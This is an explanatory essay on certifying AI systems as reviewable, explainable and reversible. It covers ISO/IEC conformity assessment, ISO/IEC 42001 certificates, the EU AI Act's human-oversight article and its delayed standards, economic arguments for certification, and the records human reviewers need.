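# Certifying AI systems as reviewable, explainable and reversible

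## What a certificate says and who stands behind it

A certificate of conformity is a written statement by an independent body that a product, an organisation or a person meets stated requirements. Electrical goods carry certification marks, factories hold certificates for quality management, and in some industries the law or the customer's contract requires a certificate. Some people now propose a certificate or label for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, to assure buyers that a person can review a system's decisions, understand the reasons for them and undo them.

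Reviewability means that a competent person can reconstruct a decision, assess it and act on the assessment. Explainability means that a given audience can understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. Reversibility means that someone can undo an output or its effects, within a stated time and to a stated extent. The European Commission's *AI Act* page, which introduces the EU's law on AI, shows why people want such assurances. It says that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether a job applicant or a benefit claimant was treated unfairly.

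### From the standard to the certificate

Two non-governmental organisations in Geneva write many of the international standards behind certificates. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic technology, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers most other sectors, and the two work jointly on information technology, including AI. Neither certifies anyone itself, so the common phrase "certified by ISO" is wrong. ISO also forbids the use of its logo in connection with certification. The IEC is somewhat more involved in certification. Since 1974 it has run worldwide certification systems with common rules, but as David Hanlon explains on the IEC's blog, independent laboratories and certification bodies do the testing and certifying, and they assess one another's work.

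Conformity assessment is the general term for all such checking. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), a guide for people who draft standards, defines it as a demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements, and counts testing, inspection, auditing and certification among its forms. The maker, the customer or an outsider can do it. In certification, an independent body gives its assurance in writing.

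The certifier is usually a private company, and it can seek accreditation, a formal finding, usually by a national body, that it is competent and impartial. For certifiers of management systems, the standard is ISO/IEC 17021-1. In January 2026, the UK's accreditation service accredited the British Standards Institution to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, according to the think tank CEPA. An international association, the Global Accreditation Cooperation, sits above the national bodies. It recently took over the roles of the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and its counterpart for laboratories.

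Certifiers can choose whether to apply for accreditation, as ISO's *How to become a certification body* makes clear, and ISO adds that a certifier without accreditation is not necessarily disreputable. But the buyer is left with two certificates that look alike and have very different backing. One way to tell them apart is to search IAF CertSearch, an online database that, according to ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification*, holds only accredited certificates. A certificate missing from the database may come from an unaccredited certifier or may be fake, and the buyer has to ask the certifier or the national accreditation body to find out which.

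### Requirements and guidance

A standard can support a certificate only if it contains requirements, which can be identified by their verbs. The drafting rules in ISO/IEC's *Verbal forms for the expression of provisions* (2011) use "shall" for a requirement, which a user has to meet to conform to the standard, and "should" for a recommendation. They forbid "must" as a substitute for "shall" so that readers don't confuse a standard's requirements with legal obligations.

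An assessor cannot find that an organisation has met or failed to meet a document made up of recommendations, because an organisation that considers a recommendation and rejects it has not broken any rule. ISO 26000, the guidance standard on social responsibility, is the standard example. Its text rules out certification, and within weeks of its publication in November 2010 the IAF resolved that there would be no accredited certification to it. ANSI, the American member body of ISO, reproduces the resolution in *It's Crystal Clear* (2010). In it, the IAF also urged certifiers not to offer such certificates and asked them to report misuse to ISO.

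The same limit applies to AI. A seller can truthfully advertise that its product "follows international guidance on explainability" even though no one has checked, because the guidance contains nothing to check. Adding the word "shall" is not enough to make a requirement checkable. Two honest assessors could apply "The provider shall ensure appropriate oversight" to the same system and reach opposite verdicts.

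### Organisations, products, persons and claims

A certificate also has an object, the thing that meets the requirements, and readers often mistake one object for another. Separate standards govern the bodies that certify management systems (ISO/IEC 17021-1), products, processes and services (ISO/IEC 17065), and persons (ISO/IEC 17024). Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency. A management-system certificate would show that the developer runs its processes in a certain way, for instance by logging complaints and following them up. A product certificate would show that a particular version of the tool passed particular tests. A certificate for a person would show that the nurse who oversees the tool has passed an examination. The developer could hold the management-system certificate even if the tool ranks patients badly, and a well-qualified nurse may still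 be unable to see why the tool put one patient ahead of another.

Another route, the closest to what sellers of AI actually do, is to assess a claim under ISO/IEC 17029. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2024), a set of guidelines for such programmes, identifies this focus on claims as what distinguishes the standard from related ones. Verification confirms that a claim about what has already happened is true, and validation confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. Statements about greenhouse gas emissions are a familiar application. A company could also seek verification of a claim that its staff reviewed every automated refusal last year.

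Many claims reach the market without an outsider's backing. Practitioners call an assessment first-party when the maker checks its own work, second-party when a customer does, and third-party when an independent body does. A supplier's declaration of conformity, for which ISO/IEC 17050 sets the rules, is first-party. *Testing laboratories*, a page from IECEE, the IEC's own certification system for electrical equipment, says that third-party assessment gives the highest level of confidence but costs more. IECEE has an interest in making the claim about confidence. Because of the higher cost, it sees a place for third-party assessment where a large market makes it profitable or legislation requires it. A self-declaration still has some value because the maker may have to answer for it, but the buyer relies on the maker's honesty and on the chance that someone else will check.

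### The parts of a testable claim

The 2026 ISO/IEC guide calls for drafters to separate three kinds of provision: the requirements for an object, the methods for testing it, and the rules of the scheme under which someone issues a statement. This means that a claim an outsider can test has six parts: the object and its version, a property, the threshold for passing, a test method, the conditions of use, and the period for which the result is valid.

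The European standard for children's high chairs, EN 14988, is an ordinary example. It is subtitled "Requirements and test methods" and has dated versions. As the testing company Intertek reports in *EU updates harmonised standards General Product Safety Regulation*, a 2024 version has replaced the 2020 version, which remains usable until 27 October 2027. The standard also has legal weight. Under the European Commission's *Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/901* (2026), authorities presume that a product that complies with a standard on the Commission's list meets the general safety requirement of EU law, for the risks that the standard covers. This presumption of conformity starts on the day the EU's Official Journal publishes the reference to the standard.

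| Part of the claim | A child's high chair | "This AI is explainable" |
|---|---|---|
| Object and version | One model of chair, as the maker sells it | "This AI", with no version or configuration |
| Property | Stability, for example | "Explainable", but to whom, and about what? |
| Threshold | The chair stays upright under a set load | Empty |
| Test method | A written procedure for applying the load | Empty |
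| Conditions of use | A child of the intended age, a chair assembled as instructed | Empty |
| Period of validity | The 2020 version of the standard serves until 27 October 2027 | Empty |

No finding could show a claim in the right-hand column to be false. For example, a firm can call its product explainable if the software colours in the regions of an X-ray that most influenced a diagnosis, but also if it prints a paragraph of reasons that had no influence on the decision.

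A maker can fill these gaps by making a more specific claim. To take an invented example, it might claim that recruiters who read the explanations from version 4.2 of its CV-ranking tool can predict, at least nine times in ten, how the ranking will change when one entry in a CV changes. It might add that a laboratory tested this with fifty recruiters on German applications for office jobs, and that the result lapses with the next model update or after a year. People could still dispute whether successful prediction amounts to understanding, but the claim would be definite and a laboratory could repeat the test.

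The version, the period of validity and the threshold are harder to specify on a certificate for AI than on one for furniture. A chair stays as it was when sold, but the provider of an online AI service can replace the model behind it overnight, so the version and period of validity matter much more for AI. The threshold is hard to set for a different reason. Engineers can measure how often recruiters misread an explanation, but deciding how often is too often requires a judgement about what job applicants should have to put up with, and no laboratory can make that judgement for them.

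### The three claims in the EU AI Act

The law closest to the three claims is the EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sorts AI systems by risk. Its high-risk class includes software for sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing credit. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or markets it under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it. Article 14, *Human Oversight*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while in use.

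Under paragraph 4, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, to monitor it, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able "to correctly interpret" the output, to "disregard, override or reverse" it, to decide not to use the system, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Paragraph 4 partly supports all three claims, but none fits exactly. Interpreting an output doesn't require knowing the reasons for it. A doctor may understand what a risk score of 80 per cent means without knowing how the system arrived at it. A bank can reverse an output without reversing its effects, for example by changing a refusal into an approval after the applicant has already lost the house. Reviewability isn't mentioned specifically. It draws on the duties about understanding and monitoring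 and on the power to override, but the paragraph contains nothing about reconstructing a past decision.

Of the six parts, Article 14 supplies an object (a high-risk system), a set of properties, and conditions of use (the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse). It has the words "as appropriate and proportionate" instead of a threshold, and it has no test method. The article's only number is in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The rule doesn't specify how well they must check, and EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

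EU product law deliberately leaves such gaps for harmonised standards to fill. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard. Once the Official Journal has cited it, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, as with the high chair. Providers can also show compliance in other ways. For most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside certifier.

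### The timetable and the first standard

The standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, and the standards bodies missed both dates, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026. EU legislators responded by postponing the high-risk duties, including Article 14, through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and dated 8 July 2026. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in products already under EU safety rules. Systems in service before those dates come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, as the law firm Mayer Brown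 notes in *EU AI Act News* (2026), though the position of public authorities is less clear.

One standard is now available, EN 18286 on quality management for providers of AI systems, which CEN and CENELEC published in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the Official Journal cited it on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Providers who follow EN 18286 can therefore claim a narrow presumption of conformity. The law firm CMS, analysing the draft in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, explained that the presumption attaches to the "shall" clauses and covers only the legal requirements that an annex to the standard maps out. The main one is Article 17, on quality management.

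EN 18286 changes fairly little for the three claims, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything." The draft text, in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has clauses on design, validation, changes to a system, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. A provider with good procedures for all of these is more likely to notice that overseers cannot understand its product, but it can have those procedures even if no one has established that an overseer interpreted any output correctly.

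As of October 2026, the other standards for high-risk systems, including the one on human oversight, were still in development, so no provider could yet obtain a presumption of conformity with Article 14 by following a standard. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It points instead to a code of practice, but following the code does not give providers a presumption of conformity.

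Any thresholds and test methods for Article 14 will therefore come largely from standards committees, whose work outsiders find hard to follow. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

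## The case for certification and the comparison with ISO quality standards

The EU's law creates demand for certificates, but researchers, auditors and campaigners have also proposed their own schemes. Most make an economic argument that buyers cannot judge an AI system, so someone competent should judge it for them. Some also cite ISO's management standards as evidence that certificates can change how companies behave.

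### The proposals

In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) start from information asymmetry, where a seller knows more about a product than the buyer does. They consider it acute in AI because the systems are often complex and opaque, and users usually lack the data and expertise to understand them. A certifier narrows the gap by examining what outsiders can't see and reporting to them. This gives developers a reason to improve, since they get credit for meeting a higher standard and risk exposure if they fall short. They use "certification" more loosely than ISO does, including makers who certify themselves, though they acknowledge the conflict of interest.

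They also distinguish two kinds of hidden property. Outsiders can detect a credence attribute, such as explainability across a wide range of uses, only as a trend over many observations or at great cost. Outsiders cannot detect a Potemkin attribute, such as whether the developer tested the system thoroughly before release, without inside information.

A working group of academics, auditors and companies spent two years studying how AI certification could work in practice. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the group concludes that certification is almost ready but not yet in operation. Experienced certifiers exist, and technology companies are used to security and privacy audits, but the group finds too little demand and no agreement on what a certificate should establish. It wants governments to set the objectives for certification because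 it doubts that standards committees have the legitimacy to decide what society should expect of AI developers. It also wants governments to favour certified systems when they buy AI.

The Forum on Information and Democracy's *A Voluntary Certification Mechanism for Public Interest AI* (2024) proposes a consumer label modelled on Fairtrade. The Forum carries out the work of a partnership endorsed by 54 states. Its label would cover AI systems that the public uses directly, and a product would either pass or fail. The provider would first assess itself, and then an independent body accredited to certify products would decide. The criteria include the company's human rights policy, governance and working conditions as well as the system's transparency. Because the label combines so many criteria, a buyer would learn little from a pass about whether a system's decisions can be explained.

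*AI & human rights* (Runyon, 2025), an article for the Thomson Reuters Institute, describes a proposal by Shoshana Rosenberg, a data protection expert who co-founded Women in AI Governance. Rosenberg wants certification programmes to include standards of "minimum viable explainability". A system would meet the minimum if the people it affects could understand the outcome and the factors behind it well enough to assess the decision and act on it. This definition is more specific than most claims of explainability because it identifies the explanation's audience and purpose, but certifiers would still need a numerical threshold for "well enough" and a way to test whether a system meets it.

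*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) contains the most detailed treatment of reviewability. It covers standards under the AI Act, but a private certifier could use the same requirements. Bisconti and Galisai suggest logs that record the inputs, the outputs, the model version, the data the model drew on and any actions it took through other software, so that an investigator can reconstruct what happened. Operators would also have an interface where they can inspect the main variables in a decision, record what they decided and override the output, although an override would not undo the output's effects.

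### The argument in five premises

The economic argument behind these proposals has the following steps:

1. Buyers cannot see whether a system is reviewable, explainable or reversible.
2. A certifier can see it.
3. A certificate conveys the certifier's finding to buyers.
4. Buyers reward the certified product.
5. Sellers therefore supply products with the property.

The Forum supports its case for certification with the economist George Akerlof's theory of the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. To use invented figures, suppose that half of all CV-ranking tools give faithful explanations and half give decorative ones. A faithful tool costs €80 per user to supply and is worth €100 to an employer, while a decorative one costs €30 and is worth €40. Employers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, €70. At that price the makers of faithful tools lose €10 on each sale,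 so they leave the market. Employers then realise that only decorative tools remain and pay no more than €40. With a reliable certificate, employers would pay up to €100 for a faithful tool, and its maker could afford any certificate that cost less than €20 per user.

#### Can buyers see the property?

The claim that buyers lack information about the systems they buy applies best to explainability. An employer might need thousands of applications, and a way of checking the reasons, to discover that a tool's explanations are wrong. The claim applies less well to reversing an output, because a bank can try to change a refusal during a trial period and see whether the software allows it.

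Reviewability involves a different information gap, between the buyer of an AI system and the public. The buyer is often the deployer, who employs the reviewers and can find out how many minutes they spend on a case. A benefit claimant or job applicant can't see the review and doesn't choose the product.

#### Can a certifier see it?

A certifier has two advantages over a single buyer. It can collect data from many uses, and it can ask for access to internal records. Access is of little use without verification methods, and in 2021 Cihon and colleagues found that methods for verifying fairness, explainability, safety and security were still under development. They judged documentation of training data and models to be the most mature area. Some certification schemes now test AI systems directly, but the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* states that no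 widely adopted standard fully addresses whether a model performs consistently after retraining.

According to the Schwartz Reisman group, certification is also harder when a company buys a ready-made model from a developer who knew nothing of its eventual use, or combines it with other components that are just as opaque. The certifier then has to work out who can answer for each part. The group finds no AI equivalent of the model of cloud computing roles that the US standards agency NIST published in 2011. A certifier can therefore reliably check some things, such as whether logs exist, but can check others only where somebody has developed a test.

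#### Does the certificate convey the finding?

Even a correct finding can mislead readers who misunderstand what it covers. The Schwartz Reisman group reports that people often mistake management-system certificates for product certificates. It also finds that assessors already misuse guidance documents as a basis for conformity assessment, although the requirements in them may be much less thorough than those in a standard written for the purpose.

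Certificates must also be accurate. Cihon and colleagues use the term "symbol-substance decoupling" for the failure that occurs when a product is certified but doesn't meet the criteria. A few errors need not destroy the market. In the example above, suppose that a certificate costs €5 per user, that every faithful tool gets one, and that a share *q* of the decorative tools get one by mistake. The average certified tool is then worth (100 + 40*q*) / (1 + *q*) euros. The makers of faithful tools need at least €85 to cover their costs, so they stay in the market only if *q* is no more than one third. Above that share, employers rationally pay less than €85, and the certificate no longer helps the makers of faithful tools. The exact limit depends on the invented figures, but any such market has a limit on the share of errors it can tolerate.

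To reduce errors, Cihon and colleagues recommend repeated assessment by qualified, independent assessors who gather their own evidence beyond the applicant's documents. They also warn that a burdensome assessment may cause the opposite error by deterring developers who would have passed.

#### Do buyers reward it?

The Forum supports a label but doubts that consumers would choose responsible AI even with full information, and it calls for campaigns to create demand. It notes that Fairtrade goods have remained something of a niche, and that forests certified by the Forest Stewardship Council make up only 5 per cent of the world's forests. Studies cited by the Forum nevertheless found that the Council's label has affected the environment, working conditions and legislation, so a label can evidently do some good without a large market share.

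Companies are more responsive, because their customers can require a certificate before doing business with them. Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, reports that Microsoft requires certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, from suppliers in its assurance programme that use AI in high-risk ways. Sigman works for Schellman, a certifier that profits from such rules, but the requirement is a concrete example of demand. Governments could also require certificates from their suppliers. Insurance may be another source of demand. The Schwartz Reisman group describes warranties and policies that cover AI underperformance, for which insurers commission their own checks. Insurers have good reason to want those checks to be accurate, because they pay for failures.

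These buyers may not want what the people affected by the systems want. A company that buys a hiring tool may care about speed and legal risk, but it will care about an applicant's interest in a truthful explanation only if the law, its reputation or its own principles give it a reason to. The Forum cites an analysis suggesting that AI systems work well for those who pay for them, but not necessarily for those they affect.

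#### Do sellers supply it?

If buyers reward a certificate, sellers have a reason to obtain it, but they may be able to do so without having the property it certifies. Cihon and colleagues use the term "symbolic adoption" for a company adopting the criteria in name without changing its practices. They expect less of this where assessments are accurate and failure is expensive, for instance because customers leave. The seller usually chooses and pays the certifier, which is a further complication.

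Sellers can also meet the criteria honestly and still miss the purpose, which Cihon and colleagues call "means-ends decoupling". Suppose a certifier requires a written reason for every refused application. A developer could comply by adding a language model that composes plausible reasons after the decision, and the applicants would be no better informed. Rules can also cause harm elsewhere, for example when a performance requirement raises energy use.

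As a remedy, the paper recommends putting less weight on rigid rules and more on a company's internal culture. A broad commitment to explain decisions well is harder to game than a precise rule, but it is also harder to check, because two assessors may disagree about whether a company has honoured it. Careful drafting cannot remove this trade-off, but a certifier can reduce it by measuring the result, such as whether applicants understand the reason for a decision, and leaving the method to the developer.

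### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

Cihon and colleagues found in 2021 that existing AI certification schemes covered systems, people and organisations but neglected the management of processes. The best-known AI certificate now covers process management. It is based on ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the IEC published in December 2023 and which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces as an identical Indian standard. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause structure as other ISO management standards, including ISO 9001 on quality and ISO 14001 on the environment, so they are closely comparable.

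An organisation first decides which of its activities the system will cover. It adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, and sets objectives that must be "measurable (if practicable)". It then defines criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its risks against them, and chooses measures, called controls, to manage those risks. It must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, including through foreseeable misuse.

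An annex supplies 38 controls for comparison. The organisation doesn't have to use all of them and can design its own, but it must produce a "statement of applicability" that justifies what it includes and leaves out. It can justify leaving out a control on the grounds that its own risk assessment found the control unnecessary. The organisation must also carry out internal audits, have top management review the results, and correct failures and their causes.

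The organisation therefore sets much of the standard it has to meet. For example, a company that sells a hiring tool might aim to answer 95 per cent of applicants' requests for an explanation within ten days. An auditor can check whether the company measures this, whether it meets the target and what it does when it falls short. But the company could meet the target even if its explanations were false.

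The controls give some support to two of the three claims, reviewability and explainability. For reviewability, the organisation has to keep event logs at least while a system is in use, though the control doesn't specify what they must contain. Guidance in a second annex lists human oversight among the areas that can require defined roles. The support for explainability is weaker. According to the introduction, automated decisions that nobody can explain may need special management. One control requires the organisation to give users "the necessary information", but the organisation decides what is necessary. None of the 38 controls mentions undoing an output or its effects. The nearest provision is the general duty to correct a failure to meet a requirement and deal with its consequences. A wrongful refusal of credit would come under that duty only if it broke a requirement.

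### How the audit proceeds and who holds certificates

According to Sigman, an audit has two stages. In the first, which typically takes a day or two, the auditor examines the policies and documents to see whether the design of the management system is ready for a full audit. In the second, which usually lasts one to three weeks, auditors interview staff, observe processes and collect evidence that the organisation does what its documents describe. The certifier issues the certificate once the organisation has dealt with any failures. It is valid for three years, with a shorter surveillance audit of a sample of the controls in each of the second and third years. After that, the organisation needs another full audit.

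Auditors also have to meet requirements. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific rules to the general ones for certifiers of management systems, according to iTeh's catalogue page, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). Accredited certifiers were slow to appear in some countries. The British Standards Institution announced its UK accreditation in November 2025, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025), although CEPA dates it to January 2026. In the meantime, according to Sigman, one organisation caused confusion when it announced, before ISO and the IEC had published the final draft, that it was the first to hold a certificate.

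CEPA reports that by 2026 the holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates included Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced its certificate in November 2024 for four services: Bedrock, through which customers use AI models; Q Business, an assistant for companies; Textract, which reads documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. In November 2025 AWS passed its first surveillance audit with no findings. According to AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, Schellman, which the American accreditation body ANAB accredits, issued the certificate, and it covers AWS's process for managing AI across the listed services.

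A welfare office might use Textract to read scanned applications. The office learns from the certificate that an accredited certifier examined how AWS manages the risks of that service and found that it met the standard. It doesn't learn how often the software misreads a date of birth, whether its own clerks would notice the error, or whether it could restore a payment that it had wrongly stopped. The last two depend on the office. AWS tells customers that its certificate doesn't extend to them.

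Other certificate holders have chosen different scopes. Microsoft's covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, its AI assistants for office work. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page describes a much wider scope, covering the company's consumer and business AI products and models. The AIQI Consortium confirms that a single department can count as the organisation. Because the same badge can represent very different amounts of scrutiny, a buyer has to read the scope on the certificate.

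### Governance and behaviour

A careful buyer can solve the problem of a narrow scope. A more basic limitation is that every management-system certificate attests to how a company works, even when it names a product. *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a South Korean maker of face and fingerprint readers whose certificate covers the AI in several lines of door readers. A building manager would need a different document to find out how often a reader admits a stranger.

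Certificate holders sometimes describe the certificate in broader terms. Anthropic (2025) accurately called its certificate independent validation of a framework for managing AI risks, and listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the framework's elements. The developer does this testing, and the certifier checks that the developer has a process for it and follows it. A hurried reader could conclude that the certifier had verified the behaviour itself.

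The certificate's defenders reasonably reply that good governance tends to produce better products. Suppose an applicant complains that a hiring tool's explanation refers to a job she never had. Under the standard, a company that treats this as a failure must look for the cause, check for similar errors, and keep a record that the next auditor can read. Without such a system, the complaint might remain in someone's inbox. These records also make later reviews possible, so the management system supports the claim of reviewability more directly than the claims of explainability and reversibility.

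The Schwartz Reisman group takes a middle position. It wants to start with existing management tools as a workaround until researchers develop better tests, but it doubts that a management-system certificate will satisfy laws that concern specific high-risk systems. It recommends joint certificates that combine an audit of the organisation with an assessment of the product.

### What happened to companies that adopted ISO 9001 and ISO 14001

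The older standards have been in use long enough for researchers to study whether better management leads to better results. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) used a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California to compare those that adopted ISO 9001 with those that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among the survivors, sales, employment and pay grew faster at the adopters. Injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not.

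This is encouraging for certification, with two reservations. First, matching makes the two groups alike in characteristics that researchers can observe, but ambition is hard to observe, and ambitious or well-run companies may be more likely to seek a certificate. Second, the study measured how companies and their employees fared, and a company can survive and grow because its products improved, because customers insisted on the certificate, or both.

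Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch (2005) describe a disagreement about the ISO 9000 series, which includes ISO 9001. Some believe that the standards improve quality or productivity inside a company or help it gain customers. Others consider them too generic to improve performance, but accept that certification can signal good management. That signal may be enough for a buyer choosing between two suppliers, since it identifies the better one whether or not the standards improved it. A government that wants AI systems in general to become more explainable needs more than a signal, because certification can identify companies whose systems are already explainable without leading any company to improve.

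Cihon and colleagues report in their review that companies with ISO 14001 certification are more likely to have environmental management practices in place, and that companies with these practices tend to perform better environmentally. They conclude that a well-designed programme can make certificates reflect what companies actually do, and they cite similar evidence for the ISO 9000 series.

The two findings do not by themselves prove that certified companies pollute less, because two positive correlations don't guarantee a third. If certification and performance each had a correlation of 0.5 with the practices, their correlation with each other could lie anywhere from −0.5 to 1. It would be 0.25 if certification were related to performance only through the practices. Stronger correlations would narrow the range, and comparing certified and uncertified plants directly would avoid the problem.

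Some companies adopt a standard in name only. Cihon and colleagues report that the same company may follow some parts of a standard and treat others as paperwork, sometimes because its managers disagree about whether the criteria matter. Some studies have also found that companies with higher revenues adopt standards more thoroughly because they can afford to. If the pattern holds for AI, certificates held by large technology companies would be more trustworthy on average than those held by small vendors, which, as CEPA notes, may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors. Buyers also know less about small vendors, so they have more need of a reliable certificate from them.

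### Where AI strains the comparison

Critics of AI certification often object that a model can give different outputs for the same input. Bisconti and Galisai take this objection seriously, since a standard needs methods that independent laboratories can apply with consistent results. They propose requiring stable measurements instead of identical outputs. If a laboratory tests a hiring tool's explanations twice, the wording may differ, but the share of recruiters who understand them should be the same within a stated margin.

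No two bolts are identical, so manufacturers set tolerances and inspect samples. If an inspector checks 300 randomly chosen bolts and finds no defects, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of the bolts are defective. The same calculation works for 300 explanations from an AI system, so variable outputs alone don't invalidate the comparison with ISO quality standards. But the calculation holds only if the tested cases resemble those the system will meet later, and choosing such a sample is difficult.

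Frequent updates are a greater problem for product certificates than for management-system certificates. The version that a laboratory tested may soon be off the market, but the management system remains in place, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to control planned changes and to reassess the risks when it proposes significant ones. Manufacturers with ISO 9001 certificates also change their products. However, a management-system certificate still leaves the buyer without evidence about the new version. Repeating every test after every change could be prohibitively expensive, so Bisconti and Galisai suggest that providers monitor some properties continuously and specify in advance which changes require a new evaluation.

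Updates can also make an AI system's past decisions harder to review, a problem with no close parallel in a bolt factory. To reconstruct a decision from last March, a reviewer may need the model that was running then. The Schwartz Reisman group asks whether developers can reproduce past versions at all. A certifier could, for example, require providers to keep each version for as long as people can appeal its decisions.

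Certification is hardest when a system's use is open-ended. A hiring tool has a specific purpose, so a certifier can collect typical applications and decide what counts as an error, but a general chatbot may help with both a tax return and a medical question. Even for a narrower system, the acceptable error rate depends on the setting. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a rate of missed cases acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose general standards for the methods and a separate profile for each sector, with suitable thresholds. This would extend certification to many specialised systems, but it would help less with a general-purpose product whose provider cannot list its uses.

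Software can be certified. The Schwartz Reisman group cites IEC 61508, a standard for safety-critical electronic systems, as a case where structured risk assessment has long produced good results, even when engineers could not foresee every problem. Staff training, record-keeping, complaint handling and the assignment of responsibility also work much as they do in other industries, whatever the model produces.

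Customers also catch some of the defects that ISO 9001 auditors miss, because they notice and complain when a bolt doesn't fit, whereas a job applicant who gets a convincing but false explanation from an AI system may never find out. ISO 14001 is the closer parallel here, since a factory's neighbours cannot see how it manages its waste and don't buy its products. But researchers can measure pollution, so they could test whether the practices behind the certificate made a difference. A similar study of AI certificates would first need an agreed measure of how often reviewers catch errors, how faithful explanations are, or how fully a harmful decision can be undone.

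## Reviewability and whether human reviewers find errors

Certifying an AI system as reviewable involves two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the records of a decision allow someone to review it, and the second is that the people who review decisions find the errors in them. A company can keep complete records that nobody reads critically, and even an alert reviewer can do little about a decision whose inputs the company has deleted.

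### What reviewability means

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) develops the idea of reviewability from English administrative law, under which courts supervise the decisions of public bodies. A judge who reviews a council's refusal of housing usually asks whether the council reached the decision properly, not whether the decision was right. For example, the judge asks whether the official considered all the relevant facts and no irrelevant ones, and whether those facts were accurate. Courts review these decisions even though officials have no general duty to give reasons for them.

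Cobbe and colleagues apply this approach to automated decisions. They call a process reviewable if the organisation keeps the technical and organisational records that somebody needs to assess the system, its context and its outputs, for legal compliance or another purpose. The records cover the period from the system's commissioning to the consequences of its use and any investigation. A certifier needs a smaller unit to sample, naturally the single decision, which a competent person should be able to reconstruct, assess and act on.

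People often confuse reviewability with related terms. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines transparency as the availability of information about a system's design, data and use, and auditability as the capacity for independent evaluation against a set standard. A system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable. The paper treats reviewability as another conception of auditability and merges the two.

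For certification, it is better to treat auditing a whole system and reviewing a single case separately, because a system can pass an audit while one claimant's case remains impossible to check. Suppose a council's software recommends refusing a benefit claim. If the process is reviewable, an officer can open the claim, see that the software used an income figure from the wrong year, and approve the payment without needing to know how the software weighs income.

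Records let a reviewer find a wrong input, but if the inputs are right and the software drew a bad conclusion from them, she needs either an explanation or the time and skill to decide the claim herself.

### Records of a single decision

Cobbe and colleagues list the information that matters when an organisation uses a system to make decisions, including the model's inputs and outputs, version and time stamps, what the system shows its users and how, and what the people involved do. Some of this information remains in other files, but some is lost unless someone records it at the time.

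| Record | Why a reviewer needs it | Can anyone recover it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Input | To check that the facts were accurate and relevant | Sometimes, if nobody has since updated the case file |
| Model version and settings | To know which system produced the output | Only if someone noted the version and the provider kept a copy |
| Output | To know what the system proposed | Not reliably, because the same model may give a different answer on a second run |
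| What the first reviewer saw | To judge whether the reviewer could have noticed an error | Generally not |
| What the first reviewer did | To tell a check from a click | The final decision usually survives, but the time spent and the reasons do not |

The last two rows matter most for the claim that a human reviewed the decision. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026), a discussion on a European Commission web forum, Thokozile Phiri gives the example of a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital can probably show that the override happened, but Phiri asks whether it could also show what was on the screen, how confident the system appeared, and whether the clinician could have intervened at that moment. Royce Priem replies that some of these facts exist only while the system is running, so later documentation cannot recover them.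 The participants write as individuals, and Phiri promotes their own record-keeping framework, but Priem's point does not depend on who makes it. If a payment had already left the account when the officer opened the file, only a record from that moment would show that her review came too late.

Reasons raise a similar problem. A reviewer who writes them down months later may, quite sincerely, give reasons that fit what has happened since.

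The guide to human oversight from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends recording both the action the system proposed and the action the person finally took, so that an auditor can calculate how often reviewers depart from the system. The auditor still can't tell how carefully a reviewer considered a case before agreeing, because an approval after ten minutes of reading leaves the same entry as an approval after two seconds. Recording the time spent and the documents opened would help to distinguish them, although a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

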